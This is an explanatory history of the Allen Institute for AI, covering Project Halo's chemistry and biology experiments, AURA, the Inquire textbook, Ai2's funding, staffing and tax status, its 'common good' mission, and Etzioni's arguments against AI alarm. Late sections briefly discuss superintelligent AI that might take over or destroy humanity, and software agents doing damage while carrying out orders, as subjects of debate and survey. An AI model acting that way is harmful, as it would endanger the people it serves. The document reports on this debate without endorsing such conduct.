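# The founding and early mission of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2)

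## What had Paul Allen tried in AI before he founded the institute?

From the early 2000s, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded a research programme called Project Halo. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, grew out of it. Allen announced the institute in September 2013, and it opened in January 2014. Peter Clark, who worked on Project Halo, has been at Ai2 since the beginning and became its interim chief executive in March 2026.

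Allen's interest in thinking machines was even older. *paul allen and machines* (2013), a repost of an October 2013 Verge article, draws on his memoir to describe how he tagged along as a boy to his father's job at a library, felt overwhelmed by how much it held, and daydreamed about a threatened civilisation that saves itself by finding a trove of knowledge. In 1977, two years after Microsoft was founded, Allen told an interviewer that "in order to be truly intelligent, computers must understand", and added that "understand" was probably the critical word. Markoff quoted the line in *Innovators of Intelligence Look to Past* (2014) for The New York Times. Allen wanted a machine that could reason its way to an answer nobody had written down, whereas a search engine could only find existing text.

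Project Halo began by having people write knowledge into a computer by hand, and it stayed with that method for most of a decade. They wrote facts and rules in a formal language and stored them in a knowledge base, from which a program could draw conclusions. A program can also extract knowledge from ordinary text by itself, which researchers call machine reading. Today, developers usually train a language model on large amounts of text to predict words, then adapt it to tasks such as answering questions.

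Allen funded Project Halo through Vulcan Inc., the Seattle company that ran his investments and philanthropy. Its long-term goal was a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's science, teach it to students and help researchers outside their own specialities. Sources disagree about when the project started, mostly because they date different events. Allen had brought researchers together around the idea by 2001, according to Xconomy's *Paul Allen Hires Oren Etzioni for New Artificial Intelligence Push*. The first experiment, a six-month pilot, began in October 2002, according to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*. The Kurzweil Library's *Allen claims success in work on computers that can reason* (2003) reports that Vulcan kept the pilot secret until June 2003, when Allen claimed a preliminary success. A second phase followed at the start of 2004.

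Vulcan was wary of the phrase "artificial intelligence" at the time. The Seattle Times' *Vulcan project aims to build 'Digital Aristotle'* (2004) describes a company that was eager to distance itself from the field's overhyped failures since the 1980s and preferred the term "knowledge representation and reasoning".

### The Halo pilot

Vulcan hired three teams for the pilot. SRI International, a Californian research institute, led the first, which included Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. Cycorp, which built a very large knowledge base of common sense called Cyc, formed the second, and a company called Ontoprise formed the third. Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook, covering chemical formulas, reactions in water and equilibrium. Vulcan chose these pages because they were fairly self-contained and because a program could handle them without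 reading diagrams or reasoning about uncertainty, a consideration that counted against physics.

The teams encoded the material differently. SRI's team started from 50 sample questions and worked backwards to the knowledge each one required. Four chemists condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page digest, which engineers turned into about 150 laws and 65 terms. Ontoprise's engineers learned the chemistry themselves and started from an empty knowledge base. Cycorp added 1,000 new concepts to the thousands it already had.

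When the four months ended, Vulcan locked the three systems on its own servers and released an exam that none of the teams had seen. It had 100 questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) test, a college-level exam for American high-school students. Half were multiple choice, 25 mainly required calculations, and 25 were "free-form" questions that required a qualitative explanation. The teams then spent two weeks translating the English questions into their own formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations added no information. Three chemistry professors gave separate marks for the answers and the explanations.

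One question of the calculating kind shows what the programs did. It gives the concentration of an acid solution, 0.2 moles per litre (0.2 M), and its pH, which is 3, and asks for the acid-dissociation constant Ka, a measure of how readily the acid splits into ions. Ontoprise's program found a rule in its knowledge base that fitted these inputs. For an acid that gives up one hydrogen ion per molecule (a monoprotic acid), the rule is

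Ka = [H+][A−] / [HA]

where the square brackets stand for concentrations, H+ is the hydrogen ion, A− is what remains of the molecule, and HA is the intact acid. A pH of 3 means a hydrogen-ion concentration of 0.001. Each molecule that splits yields one ion of each kind, so [A−] is 0.001 as well. The program therefore computed Ka = 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.2 = 5.0E-6, or five millionths.

As the program solved the problem, it logged every rule it applied and the values it filled in, here 0.2 for the concentration and 3.0 for the pH. It then made a second pass to produce the explanation, treating the log as a new set of facts. A second group of rules matched each logged step to an English sentence that an engineer had written in advance, inserted the numbers, and joined the sentences together. The explanation gave the equation for Ka, then the reason the two ion concentrations are equal, then the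 arithmetic, then the step from pH to concentration. SRI's engineers attached similar text to each rule, including a list of the supporting facts that also needed explaining. Cycorp's program composed its English automatically from the whole chain of reasoning, and some of its explanations were more than 16 pages long.

The calculation treats all 0.2 M of the acid as intact, although about half a percent has split. Chemists routinely make this approximation, but all three systems failed badly on exam questions about why such approximations are permissible and when they go wrong. Their rules used the approximation without any information about why it works. They also did poorly when asked for the difference between the 3 in HNO3 and a 3 placed in front of it. The relevant facts were in their knowledge bases, but no one had supplied a method for making that comparison.

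SRI's team scored slightly higher than Ontoprise for correct answers, and Ontoprise slightly higher than Cycorp. Most of the professors' scores were above 40 percent. SRI and Ontoprise got about 70 percent on multiple choice, and Cycorp got a little over 50. Cycorp was slightly ahead on the detailed calculations, while SRI was well ahead on the free-form questions. Explanations scored lower than answers, and the professors disagreed more about them. In the multiple-choice section, all three professors liked SRI's explanations best and found Cycorp's the hardest to follow. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than the others, but this gave it no measurable advantage.

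Vulcan presented this as performance near that of the typical human candidate. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) later gave a less favorable summary, reporting that the systems answered between 30 and 50 percent of the questions correctly. The two descriptions are consistent because the AP exam converts raw marks into a grade from 1 to 5. Somewhat over 40 percent of the points was worth about a 3, and the average student got 2.8. The programs therefore matched the average candidate, who misses many of the points. The grade was also extrapolated from 70 pages to the whole syllabus, and it covered only the answers, whereas a student would also have had to read the questions unaided.

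That last point is one of three limits Gunning and colleagues acknowledge. People had translated every question into logic by hand, so the test left out the work of understanding English. It also covered only a small part of one science, so it gave little evidence of how well the method would work in biology or physics. Finally, specialists in knowledge representation had done the encoding, at about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for each team's 70 pages. At that rate, a thousand-page textbook would cost $10 million. Semantic MediaWiki reports that the main cause of wrong answers was the engineers' weak grasp of chemistry. SRI used professional chemists, which was probably its biggest advantage, and the other teams conceded that they would do the same if they could start again.

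### AURA

Phase two was meant to take the engineers out of the process. Vulcan again paid several teams, and the best system was AURA (Automated User-Centered Reasoning and Acquisition System), which SRI built with the University of Texas and Boeing. A scientist with a graduate degree would enter the knowledge after 20 hours of training, and a different person with at least a high-school education would ask the questions after 4 hours.

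The biologist worked from an electronic textbook inside the program. To encode a paragraph about cells, the biologist underlined the important words, picked matching concepts from a list that AURA suggested, and joined them in a diagram showing, for example, that a cell has a ribosome as a part and that the ribosome makes proteins. AURA turned the diagram into if-then rules. If the biologist marked "has a nucleus" as sufficient for calling something a eukaryotic cell, the program could later classify any cell with a nucleus as eukaryotic.

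Questioners typed in simplified English, with short sentences and a restricted vocabulary. One exam question describes a cell that a student sees through an electron microscope, with a wall, a nucleus and a large central vacuole, and offers four options for what it might be. The questioner had to leave out the microscope, state the facts about the cell, and ask four separate yes-or-no questions. AURA then showed its interpretation as a diagram for the questioner to approve. This took much less work than the pilot's two weeks of translation by specialists, but a person still had to do part of the interpretation.

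Vulcan hired an outside company, BBN Technologies, to test AURA in 2008 and 2009. The table gives the scores for the knowledge bases that SRI's own experienced subject experts wrote. The last column covers 50 new questions per subject that BBN and SRI picked to suit AURA's abilities, so the column before it better shows how AURA performed on an unfamiliar exam.

| Subject | Pages encoded | Share of AP syllabus | Correct, all new questions | Correct, questions picked to suit AURA |
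|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 44 | 23% | 47% | at least 70% |
| Physics | 78 | 15% | 36% | at least 70% |
| Chemistry | 67 | 11% | 18% | 44% |

(The physics figure of 36 percent comes from the published chart; the accompanying text puts it above 40.)

Chemistry, the subject of the pilot, had the worst results. The expert had fitted the knowledge base too closely to the practice questions, and AURA had no way to store procedures such as the steps for balancing a reaction. The biology results were encouraging. A newly trained biologist's knowledge base scored 21 percent on the selected questions after about 120 hours of work and 60 percent after 300. A team of three biologists in India, trained by people who had learned the system from SRI, reached 75 percent on all the new questions, well above the score of SRI's own expert. These scores somewhat overstate the system's ability, since the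 questioners already knew the right answers and could keep rephrasing until AURA produced them. No knowledge base scored much above 80 percent, even on questions its builders had seen in advance.

The cost of this work is less certain. Mark Greaves, who ran it at Vulcan, told Xconomy that the cost had dropped from $10,000 to $100 a page, with about 40 percent of questions answered correctly in a 2006 test (*Vulcan's "Digital Aristotle" Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*). But the $100 figure can hardly apply to knowledge of the quality behind the best scores. SRI's biology expert in the later evaluation spent about 600 hours on 44 pages, or nearly 14 hours a page, so $100 a page would have paid about $7 an hour.

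AURA's designers deliberately left out machine reading, which would have addressed the cost directly. They thought the project was hard enough without adding language understanding. They also did not expect any automatic method to come near the precision needed for AP questions, where one wrong relation between two concepts can spoil a chain of inference. Finally, much of physics and chemistry consists of calculations and diagrams, where they thought fully automatic methods would help little. This was a reasonable judgement in 2004, but it meant that every new page of science would need more hours from a trained scientist.

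### The textbook that answered questions

Because biology had gone best, Vulcan decided to encode a whole biology textbook. The result was Inquire, an iPad edition of *Campbell Biology*, a standard introductory text, with AURA running behind it on a remote server. *Inquire for iPad*, a June 2011 conference poster by Spaulding, Overholtzer and colleagues, describes how it worked. A student who highlighted a passage on mitochondria got suggested questions about it, and tapping one brought up an answer generated by AURA, with links to a glossary of more than 4,000 concepts. Students could also type their own questions. The system handled a few useful kinds, such as what the structure of something is, or how two things compare.

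Vulcan tested the app with three groups of about 25 students each. On a homework test, students with the printed book averaged 71 percent, those with the app but no question answering 74, and those with the full app 81, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Most of the gain appeared only when question answering was on. The groups were small, and *Inquire Biology* (Chaudhri, Cheng and colleagues, 2013) calls the experiment an initial one and the app a prototype. Even so, the experiment is the best evidence that Halo produced something useful to students.

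Writing the knowledge base was slow. The encoding began in 2010, and two years into the project four biologists in India had covered 40 percent of the book. Vulcan planned to increase the team to 18 and finish by the end of 2013. Richard Baraniuk, an engineering professor at Rice University who was building a rival textbook with machine learning, told Communications of the ACM that the goal was right but doubted that the method could scale, because another 50 books would take an enormous amount of time and money. Greaves agreed that the rival approach was cheap but said Inquire did something different, since it could answer a reader's questions about the material. That is a fair defence of the product, but it doesn't solve the problem of scaling to more books.

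By September 2013 Halo had moved some way towards Baraniuk's position. Its researchers were working on programs that drew their knowledge from science texts and crowdsourcing, with only "some manual input", Xconomy reported, and the target was now a high-school biology test. In an interview that month, Allen named the interactive-textbook project as one inspiration for Ai2, along with the victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, according to UW CSE's *NBC News* (2013), a University of Washington digest of the interview.

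The new programs were far from passing. In October 2013, a few weeks after Oren Etzioni took charge of the new institute, the Verge article reported that the system struggled with fourth-grade biology (ages nine to ten) and could not handle questions that needed a free-form answer. AURA had scored 75 percent on college-level biology, but trained biologists had written down what the textbook meant and trained questioners had reworded the exam. The new software had to do more of that work itself, which probably explains much of the drop.

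## How was the institute set up, paid for and staffed?

By September 2013, Allen had been funding Project Halo for more than ten years and still had no program that could learn science from a book without a scientist's help. Most of the reasons he gave for founding Ai2 relate to that problem. Besides the interactive textbook and Watson's win on *Jeopardy!*, he cited questions raised at his brain research institute, which he told NBC News were some of the inspiration. UW CSE quotes him on a "strange kind of race" between building a machine that can use language and finding out how the brain does it, and he said he was betting on both.

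Watson interested Allen and Etzioni partly because of what it lacked. Etzioni repeated to Xconomy a joke from the field that Watson won the quiz but didn't know it had won. In an email interview with The New York Times in December 2014, Allen wrote that he had wanted "a system that could truly reason about knowledge" and had wondered how to encode books so that a computer could answer people's questions more fully. In the same article, which UW CSE's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in NY Times* excerpts, Etzioni said he didn't want his doctor to be a program that might recommend removing a kidney but could give no reason beyond its data and its model.

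Allen had considered some kind of AI institute for years, according to UW CSE, and it was not certain that he would go ahead or choose Seattle.

### Oren Etzioni

Etzioni started as executive director in the first week of September 2013, and later held the title of chief executive. Before the institute opened in January 2014, he worked out of Vulcan's offices with fewer than ten people. He had no building yet, and Allen had not announced a budget. Ai2 gives 2014 as its founding year, and a February 2015 Puget Sound Business Journal article, excerpted in UW CSE's *PSBJ*, also describes it as having launched a year earlier.

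Etzioni had been a computer science professor at the University of Washington since 1991 and directed its Turing Center. His research on machine reading addressed the part of the problem that AURA's designers had left out. GeekWire reported that he had met Allen's team through the Digital Aristotle project. Allen publicly explained the choice by saying that Etzioni was exceptionally talented and shared his enthusiasm for helping computers acquire knowledge and reason.

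Etzioni had also founded or co-founded Netbot, which Excite bought; Farecast, which Microsoft bought in 2008; and Decide, which eBay bought in 2013. This commercial record was relevant because Allen had already paid for one laboratory that produced little.

To take the job, Etzioni gave up starting companies and what he called the "special freedoms" of a professor. He told Xconomy that the institute would need 150 percent of his time. In exchange, he got a donor who could free him from depending on the usual sources of research money. University budgets depended on short-sighted lawmakers, he said, and Defense Department funding had "its own twist". Companies steered research towards products, and universities pushed their staff to publish.

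### Two earlier Allen laboratories

Allen and Etzioni both named the Allen Institute for Brain Science as their model. Allen founded it in Seattle in 2003 with $100 million, and by 2013 it employed about 200 people. It is now part of the Allen Institute, a separate organisation from Ai2. The Allen Institute's annual report for 2012 records a new $300 million commitment from Allen for the first phase of a ten-year plan. Xconomy put his total support at $500 million by September 2013, so he had evidently given about another $100 million.

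According to its report, the brain institute worked on an industrial scale. It produced very large databases about the brain and gave them to scientists everywhere. Such a project is expensive, but its managers can plan it years ahead. Etzioni had no such plan for AI. He told GeekWire that it was "not like we have a laser trajectory", and that his institute still had fundamental questions to answer. Ai2 could still copy the way the brain institute was organized, as a nonprofit with its own full-time researchers and one very rich donor who would wait for results.

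Etzioni did not want the institute to turn out like Interval Research, a laboratory and incubator that Allen had backed until it closed in 2000. GeekWire wrote that Interval had failed to produce much of substance, and Etzioni said he would consider a repeat "a huge personal failure". He wanted to hire people who would take on big problems rather than only write theoretical papers.

### The first staff

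Etzioni planned to hire up to 20 people in the first year, including as many as ten researchers with doctorates. He expected hiring to be difficult because he was competing with Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft for the same people. Solving a deep problem in machine learning, he said, takes the same skills and training as targeting advertisements. He could offer candidates freedom from advertising work and from the pressure to publish.

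He could also draw on Project Halo. The most important person to come over was Peter Clark, who had worked at Boeing, a member of SRI's team in both phases of Halo. Clark's own page, *Peter Clark*, describes him as a founding member of Ai2 and the head of Aristo, its school-science project. He has since served twice as interim chief executive, from October 2022 to July 2023 and again from March 2026.

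Because of Ai2's legal form, public tax records give no headcount or budget for the whole institute during Allen's lifetime. It later far outgrew the first plan, with 245 employees in 2023, according to *Ai2*, an entry in Cause IQ's database of American nonprofits, and roughly 200 in March 2026, according to GeekWire. Competing with technology companies also became expensive. Pay made up more than half of the nonprofit's spending in 2022, and in 2024 two people, the chief executive and Clark, each earned over $1 million.

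### The incubator and its companies

In 2013 Etzioni predicted that people would leave the institute to start companies. He approved of this but said he was "just not going to be part of that". Ai2 then built an incubator to help them start companies, and Etzioni stayed on as the incubator's technical director when he stepped down as chief executive in 2022.

One early company, Kitt.ai, made speech and language software. The Chinese search company Baidu bought it in 2017. Ali Farhadi, a computer vision researcher who had joined Ai2 in 2015, co-founded and led Xnor.ai, whose software ran AI on small devices instead of in data centres. Apple bought Xnor.ai in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, and GeekWire ranks the sale among the institute's biggest commercial successes. Ozette, a later company, came out of a collaboration with the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center and analyses immune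 cells. In 2021 it raised $6 million from the incubator's own fund and from Madrona, the Seattle venture firm where Etzioni was a partner. StartupIntros' company profile, *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, gives a total of more than 20 companies.

These companies were at least a partial answer to the worry about Interval, since outside buyers and investors thought the work was worth paying for. Ai2 still depended on contributions, which supplied at least 99 percent of its revenue in every year from 2021 to 2024.

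### The 2018 pledge and Allen's death

In 2018 Allen pledged $125 million to the institute. Part of it was for Project Alexandria, a new programme to give machines common sense, and the rest supported research already under way. (The StartupIntros profile ties the whole sum to Alexandria.)

Common sense here means everyday knowledge, such as that a glass will probably break if dropped on a stone floor. Project Halo had never dealt with it properly, because its biologists encoded the contents of a textbook, and textbooks leave out what their readers already know. Machine reading has a similar difficulty, because people seldom write such things down. Yejin Choi managed Ai2's common-sense team, called Mosaic. In 2021 she was the highest-paid person on the nonprofit's tax return, ahead of Etzioni.

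Ai2 grew after Allen, its single donor, died on 15 October 2018. Between 2021 and 2024 it took in about $470 million in contributions, nearly four times the 2018 pledge.

### When Ai2 became a separate nonprofit

Two organisations have filed tax returns under the name Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. ProPublica, a news organisation that publishes the returns of American nonprofits, has a page for each.

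The older one was a small private foundation. ProPublica's *Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* has its tax returns going back to 2010, three years before Allen announced Ai2, so it may have begun under another name or for another purpose. It spent about $85,000 in 2014 and $709,000 in 2018. Its 2014 spending would barely have covered one senior researcher's salary, so the foundation cannot have been paying the institute's costs. Its return for 2021, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Form 990-PF* (2022), gives Vulcan's address and lists Allen's sister Jody as president and Etzioni as vice president, both unpaid and working an hour a week. The foundation's last tax year ended on 27 December 2022, with nothing left in its accounts.

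The present nonprofit dates from 2018, according to Cause IQ. The tax authorities ruled on its status in 2020, according to Charity Navigator. The earliest return on ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* covers 2021. So for most or all of Allen's lifetime, Ai2 was a nonprofit in purpose, but its main budget was held within his own organisation, and the public could not inspect it.

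| Year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $53.0 million | $43.6 million |
| 2022 | $103.2 million | $97.3 million |
| 2023 | $110.9 million | $110.9 million |
| 2024 | $205.8 million | $145.4 million |

Spending more than doubled between 2021 and 2022, but this overstates the growth in research. Ai2 (2021) announced in its April newsletter that Vulcan's environmental and conservation programmes would join the institute that September, a move that transferred existing teams from one Allen organisation to another. Clark's reported pay also rose from about $257,000 to $694,000, which suggests that the new nonprofit may have taken over some of the payroll partway through 2021. The rise in 2024 is harder to attribute to changes like these. Revenue that year exceeded spending by $60 million.

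For 2021 and 2022 Ai2 filed the tax return for public charities, but from 2023, its sixth year, it filed the one for private foundations. American law generally treats a new charity as publicly supported for its first five years. After that, the charity has to show that enough of its money comes from the wider public. An institute funded mainly by one man's fortune would have had trouble passing that test, which is probably why Ai2 changed forms.

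### After Allen

Vulcan paid for Ai2 at first, and Allen's estate took over after his death. The main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions and publicly launched in August 2025. It funds work in AI, bioscience and the environment.

The same small group has stayed in charge. In 2024 Bill Hilf, who ran Vale Group (formerly Vulcan), chaired Ai2's board, according to Ai2's *Board of Directors*. Jody Allen, the trustee of her brother's trust, was also a director, and she chairs the Fund, Ai2's largest donor.

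On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that Farhadi, who had returned from Apple to become chief executive in July 2023, was leaving. Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring him, Hanna Hajishirzi, Ranjay Krishna and Sophie Lebrecht for the group that builds its most advanced models. Hajishirzi was a leader of OLMo, Ai2's family of open language models. Krishna led work on Molmo, its models that handle both images and text, and Lebrecht was the chief operating officer. All but Lebrecht were also University of Washington professors and planned to keep those posts. Etzioni's problem from 2013 had returned and was worse, because a large company can now offer researchers more computing power than any nonprofit can, as well as higher pay.

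Hilf gave that reason on the record. He said that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep up with companies that spend billions of dollars a year was a good use of philanthropic money.

GeekWire's unnamed sources, whom it describes as people with knowledge of the situation, gave a further reason. They said the Fund was ending its yearly overall grant to Ai2 and would consider proposals instead, and that they expected it to favour real-world applications over building open models. A spokesperson for the Fund replied, without denying the move to proposals, that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the Fund was still developing its strategies. Both Hilf and the unnamed sources said that Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, so any effect on its budget would come later.

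The unnamed sources' account is plausible given the sums involved. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which for the Fund would be around $155 million. Ai2 spent $145 million in 2024. If the Fund covered that whole budget and paid out only the minimum, it would have about $10 million left for bioscience and the environment. It has already started to spend elsewhere. In 2026 the Allen Institute announced a biological design programme, supported by the Fund, in which researchers from three Seattle institutions will build open AI models and datasets. The Fund is also still assembling its own staff. *Tech Moves* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it named its first chief investment officer, Jane Dietze of Brown University, in September 2026.

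Ai2 has continued to build models. In May 2026 Clark said the institute remained committed to open models and long-term research alongside applied work in science and the environment, GeekWire reported. New models for robots and for predicting motion followed in June and July.

Other donors now matter more than they did in Allen's day. The National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia are backing a five-year, $152 million project, led by Ai2, to build open models for scientific research. Even if all of that money went to Ai2, it would come to about $30 million a year, or a fifth of what the institute spent in 2024. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google agreed in November 2026 to give about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits for a climate model. Late in 2026 Ai2 was advertising for someone to find and negotiate partnerships as part of a "reinvigorated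 partnerships function" (*Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation*).

The board began looking for a permanent chief executive in March 2026. Hilf said the board wanted a scientist who had run a nonprofit and cared about open science, and admitted that few people fit the description. Ai2's *Newsletter archive*, which runs to November 2026, includes a May interview with Clark as interim chief executive but no announcement of a successor.

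## What did "AI for the common good" mean?

When Allen hired Etzioni in September 2013, they talked mainly about a scientific problem. In Vulcan's press release, *Paul G. Allen Appoints Head of Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2013), Allen hoped to "help computers acquire knowledge and reason", and Etzioni said the goal was to "revolutionize the field". The release does not use the words "common good". Etzioni told GeekWire the same week that he wanted to go beyond "one-bit prediction", the kind of yes-or-no answer a spam filter gives, and build programs that "acquire fundamental knowledge".

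Etzioni had mostly medical uses in mind. He described to Xconomy a "tireless medical assistant" that would keep up with the literature for physicians, help prevent errors and improve care in poorly served parts of the world. Such an assistant would need encyclopedic knowledge and a way to add to it as fast as researchers published. Etzioni therefore expected the public benefit to come from solving the problem that Project Halo had left open.

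In April 2016, when GeekWire asked about hiring, Etzioni said, "Our motto is AI for the common good." He said some recruits came for the unsolved problems and others because they were "mission oriented". The next month he gave a talk of that title at EmTech Digital, a technology conference, according to the list of his essays and talks on Ai2's *Oren Etzioni*. By October 2017 the motto was being presented as Ai2's mission. The abstract of a lecture he gave that month, on Stevens Institute of Technology's *Dr. Oren Etzioni* (2017), gives the mission as "AI for the Common Good" and uses Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for scientific papers, as the example.

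By June 2018, Ai2 was using a more formal statement of its goal, which *Why Stereo Systems Won't Turn into the Death Star* (Pasovsky, 2018) quoted as "to contribute to humanity through high-impact AI research and engineering". Ai2 used both wordings in its entry for the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits, and added that it was "passionate about open science" (Partnership on AI's *Allen Institute for AI (AI2)*). After Allen's death, Ai2 combined the two on its website, where it described research and engineering "in service of the common good".

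In early 2026, the mission on Ai2's *About us* page was "Building breakthrough AI to solve the world's biggest problems". It no longer mentioned the common good or research. On the same page, Ai2 also promised "truly open AI", a phrase it had used under Farhadi to distinguish itself from OpenAI, according to an Associated Press interview in Newsday. Ai2 had adopted the new mission before the March 2026 news that its main funder was changing how it gave money, though the mission would suit a donor who preferred applied work.

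### What the phrase required of Ai2

The slogan committed Ai2 to remaining a nonprofit, publishing its research and giving away much of what it made, all of which outsiders could check. Etzioni described the institute to GeekWire as "focused on creating data and tools for science". Software Engineering Daily's *Artificial Intelligence with Oren Etzioni* (2016) presented Ai2 as a source of ample funding for open-source research. By 2021 Ai2's researchers had published nearly 700 papers and released AllenNLP, a free software library for research on language.

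Etzioni explained his thinking about openness most clearly when GeekWire asked him about OpenAI, which Elon Musk and others had started as a nonprofit in December 2015. OpenAI's leaders had begun to suggest they might keep or patent some inventions for the safety of humanity. Etzioni was "a little bit skeptical". He pointed out that anyone who patents an invention has to publish it, so a patent can hardly keep a dangerous one out of the wrong hands. He agreed with the interviewer that the real motive might be commercial licensing. His point about publication is a good argument against patents as a safety measure, but it doesn't address the case for keeping a dangerous system secret.

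The interviewer then asked whether Ai2 would ever license its own work. Etzioni replied that Ai2 was a nonprofit but had a very small incubator and had recently spun off a company. He did not rule out licensing, and licensing would not have conflicted with the motto.

Ai2 did not define the common good in any of these statements, and almost any useful research would have qualified. This was a particular problem for research that affected jobs, a subject Etzioni raised himself. He told GeekWire that automation would cause real disruption in the short run, that the driving jobs at Uber would disappear over the next 20 years, and that society had an obligation to help people cope. He mentioned a universal basic income, a negative income tax and retraining. In GeekWire's *AI2 CEO Oren Etzioni envisions an artificial intelligence 'utopia'*, he imagined people living on a guaranteed income earned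 by their machines and spending their time on art or science. Only governments could arrange most of this. Ai2's researchers could not tell from the mission whether to avoid work that might put people out of a job.

Ai2 also did not explain what it would do if it built something too dangerous to release. Its founders had little reason to plan for that, because both thought such systems were very far off.

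### Allen's argument with Kurzweil

In October 2011, two years before he announced the institute, Allen published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review with Mark Greaves of Project Halo. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who had predicted a "singularity" by 2045, a point at which machines smarter than people would change the world too fast for anyone to foresee the results. Kurzweil based the date on the exponential growth of computing power.

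Allen and Greaves replied that faster hardware would not be enough without software as capable as a human mind. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, lists the three routes to such software they considered: working out in detail how the brain produces thought, copying a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch. They thought copying a brain would fail without an understanding of how it works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes them as saying that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, since "we also need to know how everything functions together". They also thought AI research was nowhere near building a mind from scratch and showed no sign of speeding up.

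They called the underlying obstacle the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to extend and complicate their theories. Each advance therefore makes the next one harder, which works against any gain from faster computers. Breakthroughs also come irregularly, and nobody can schedule them. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, a collection of extracts, the two men accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

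Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, without appearing to have read it, and had cited only an essay from 2001. He also argued that software had been improving quickly. Computers solved one standard planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of 43,000 and faster processors for a factor of 1,000. He answered the point about the brain's complexity by arguing that the human genome, once compressed, holds only about 50 million bytes, so the brain's design cannot be endlessly complicated.

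AI Impacts found that Allen had not given enough evidence to settle the matter, because he described progress as slow without measuring it. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but Allen's argument wrongly assumed that people had to understand cognition before they could build software to match it. Developers built the language models of the 2020s by training large networks on text without a detailed theory of the brain, and they only partly understand how the finished models work. Kurzweil deserves limited credit for this, since he had expected much of the design to come from studying the brain.

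Allen's pessimism about how soon AI would advance was consistent with his decision to found an institute. If progress depends on rare insights, it makes sense to pay good scientists to look for them for many years.

### Etzioni's case against fear

Etzioni had worked on the dangers of software long before he ran Ai2. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld, a colleague at the University of Washington, published "The First Law of Robotics", a paper about how to stop a software agent from doing damage while it carries out an order. They proposed letting users list conditions that the agent must leave undisturbed, or restore when it finishes.

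By 2014 Etzioni thought the public feared AI far more than the technology justified. Musk had said that with AI "we're summoning the demon", and on 9 December Etzioni published an essay in the online magazine Backchannel called "AI won't exterminate us. It will empower us." He mainly argued that people confuse intelligence with autonomy, and that a program can be very good at a task and still have no aims of its own. He made the same point to GeekWire in 2016 about self-driving cars, saying that they are autonomous only in that they take passengers where the passengers want to go, and that they will not band together and take over the White House. He called the existential risk "just way overblown" and "hundreds of years in the future", and thought an asteroid more likely to wipe out life on Earth.

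Etzioni worried more about systems that could not explain their decisions, such as the imaginary program in his New York Times interview that advised removing his kidney. An explanation gives a doctor or patient something to check before anyone acts on the advice, which helps protect against a program's mistakes. Halo's programs could explain their answers because they logged every rule they applied. A system that learns from data usually has no such log. In July 2019, Etzioni also called in Wired for a different safeguard, automatic audits of high-stakes AI decisions, which would test a system from the outside.

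According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* (October 2016), Allen formed Ai2 partly to counter alarming messages about AI. Nothing in the 2013 statements supports that, and the magazine probably mistook the purpose of Etzioni's later campaign for one of Ai2's founding aims.

### The survey of 2016

Etzioni also tried to settle the argument with data. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity, and cited surveys of AI researchers on when human-level machines would arrive. Etzioni suspected that leading mainstream researchers would give later dates.

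In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society in the field, sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces its single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when the fellows thought it would be achieved. Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied.

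| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that measure over 92 percent of the fellows agreed with him. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, repeated some of the fellows' comments. One expected superintelligence to take centuries, "but not never", and another called Bostrom "a professional scare monger".

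Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was one of the 54 fellows who had answered "more than 25 years," but he was still worried about AI. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, wrote a reply titled *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked the fellows whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had put that question to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. The two surveys agreed on dates, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50 percent. Bostrom himself thought the typical answers gave too little weight to late dates.

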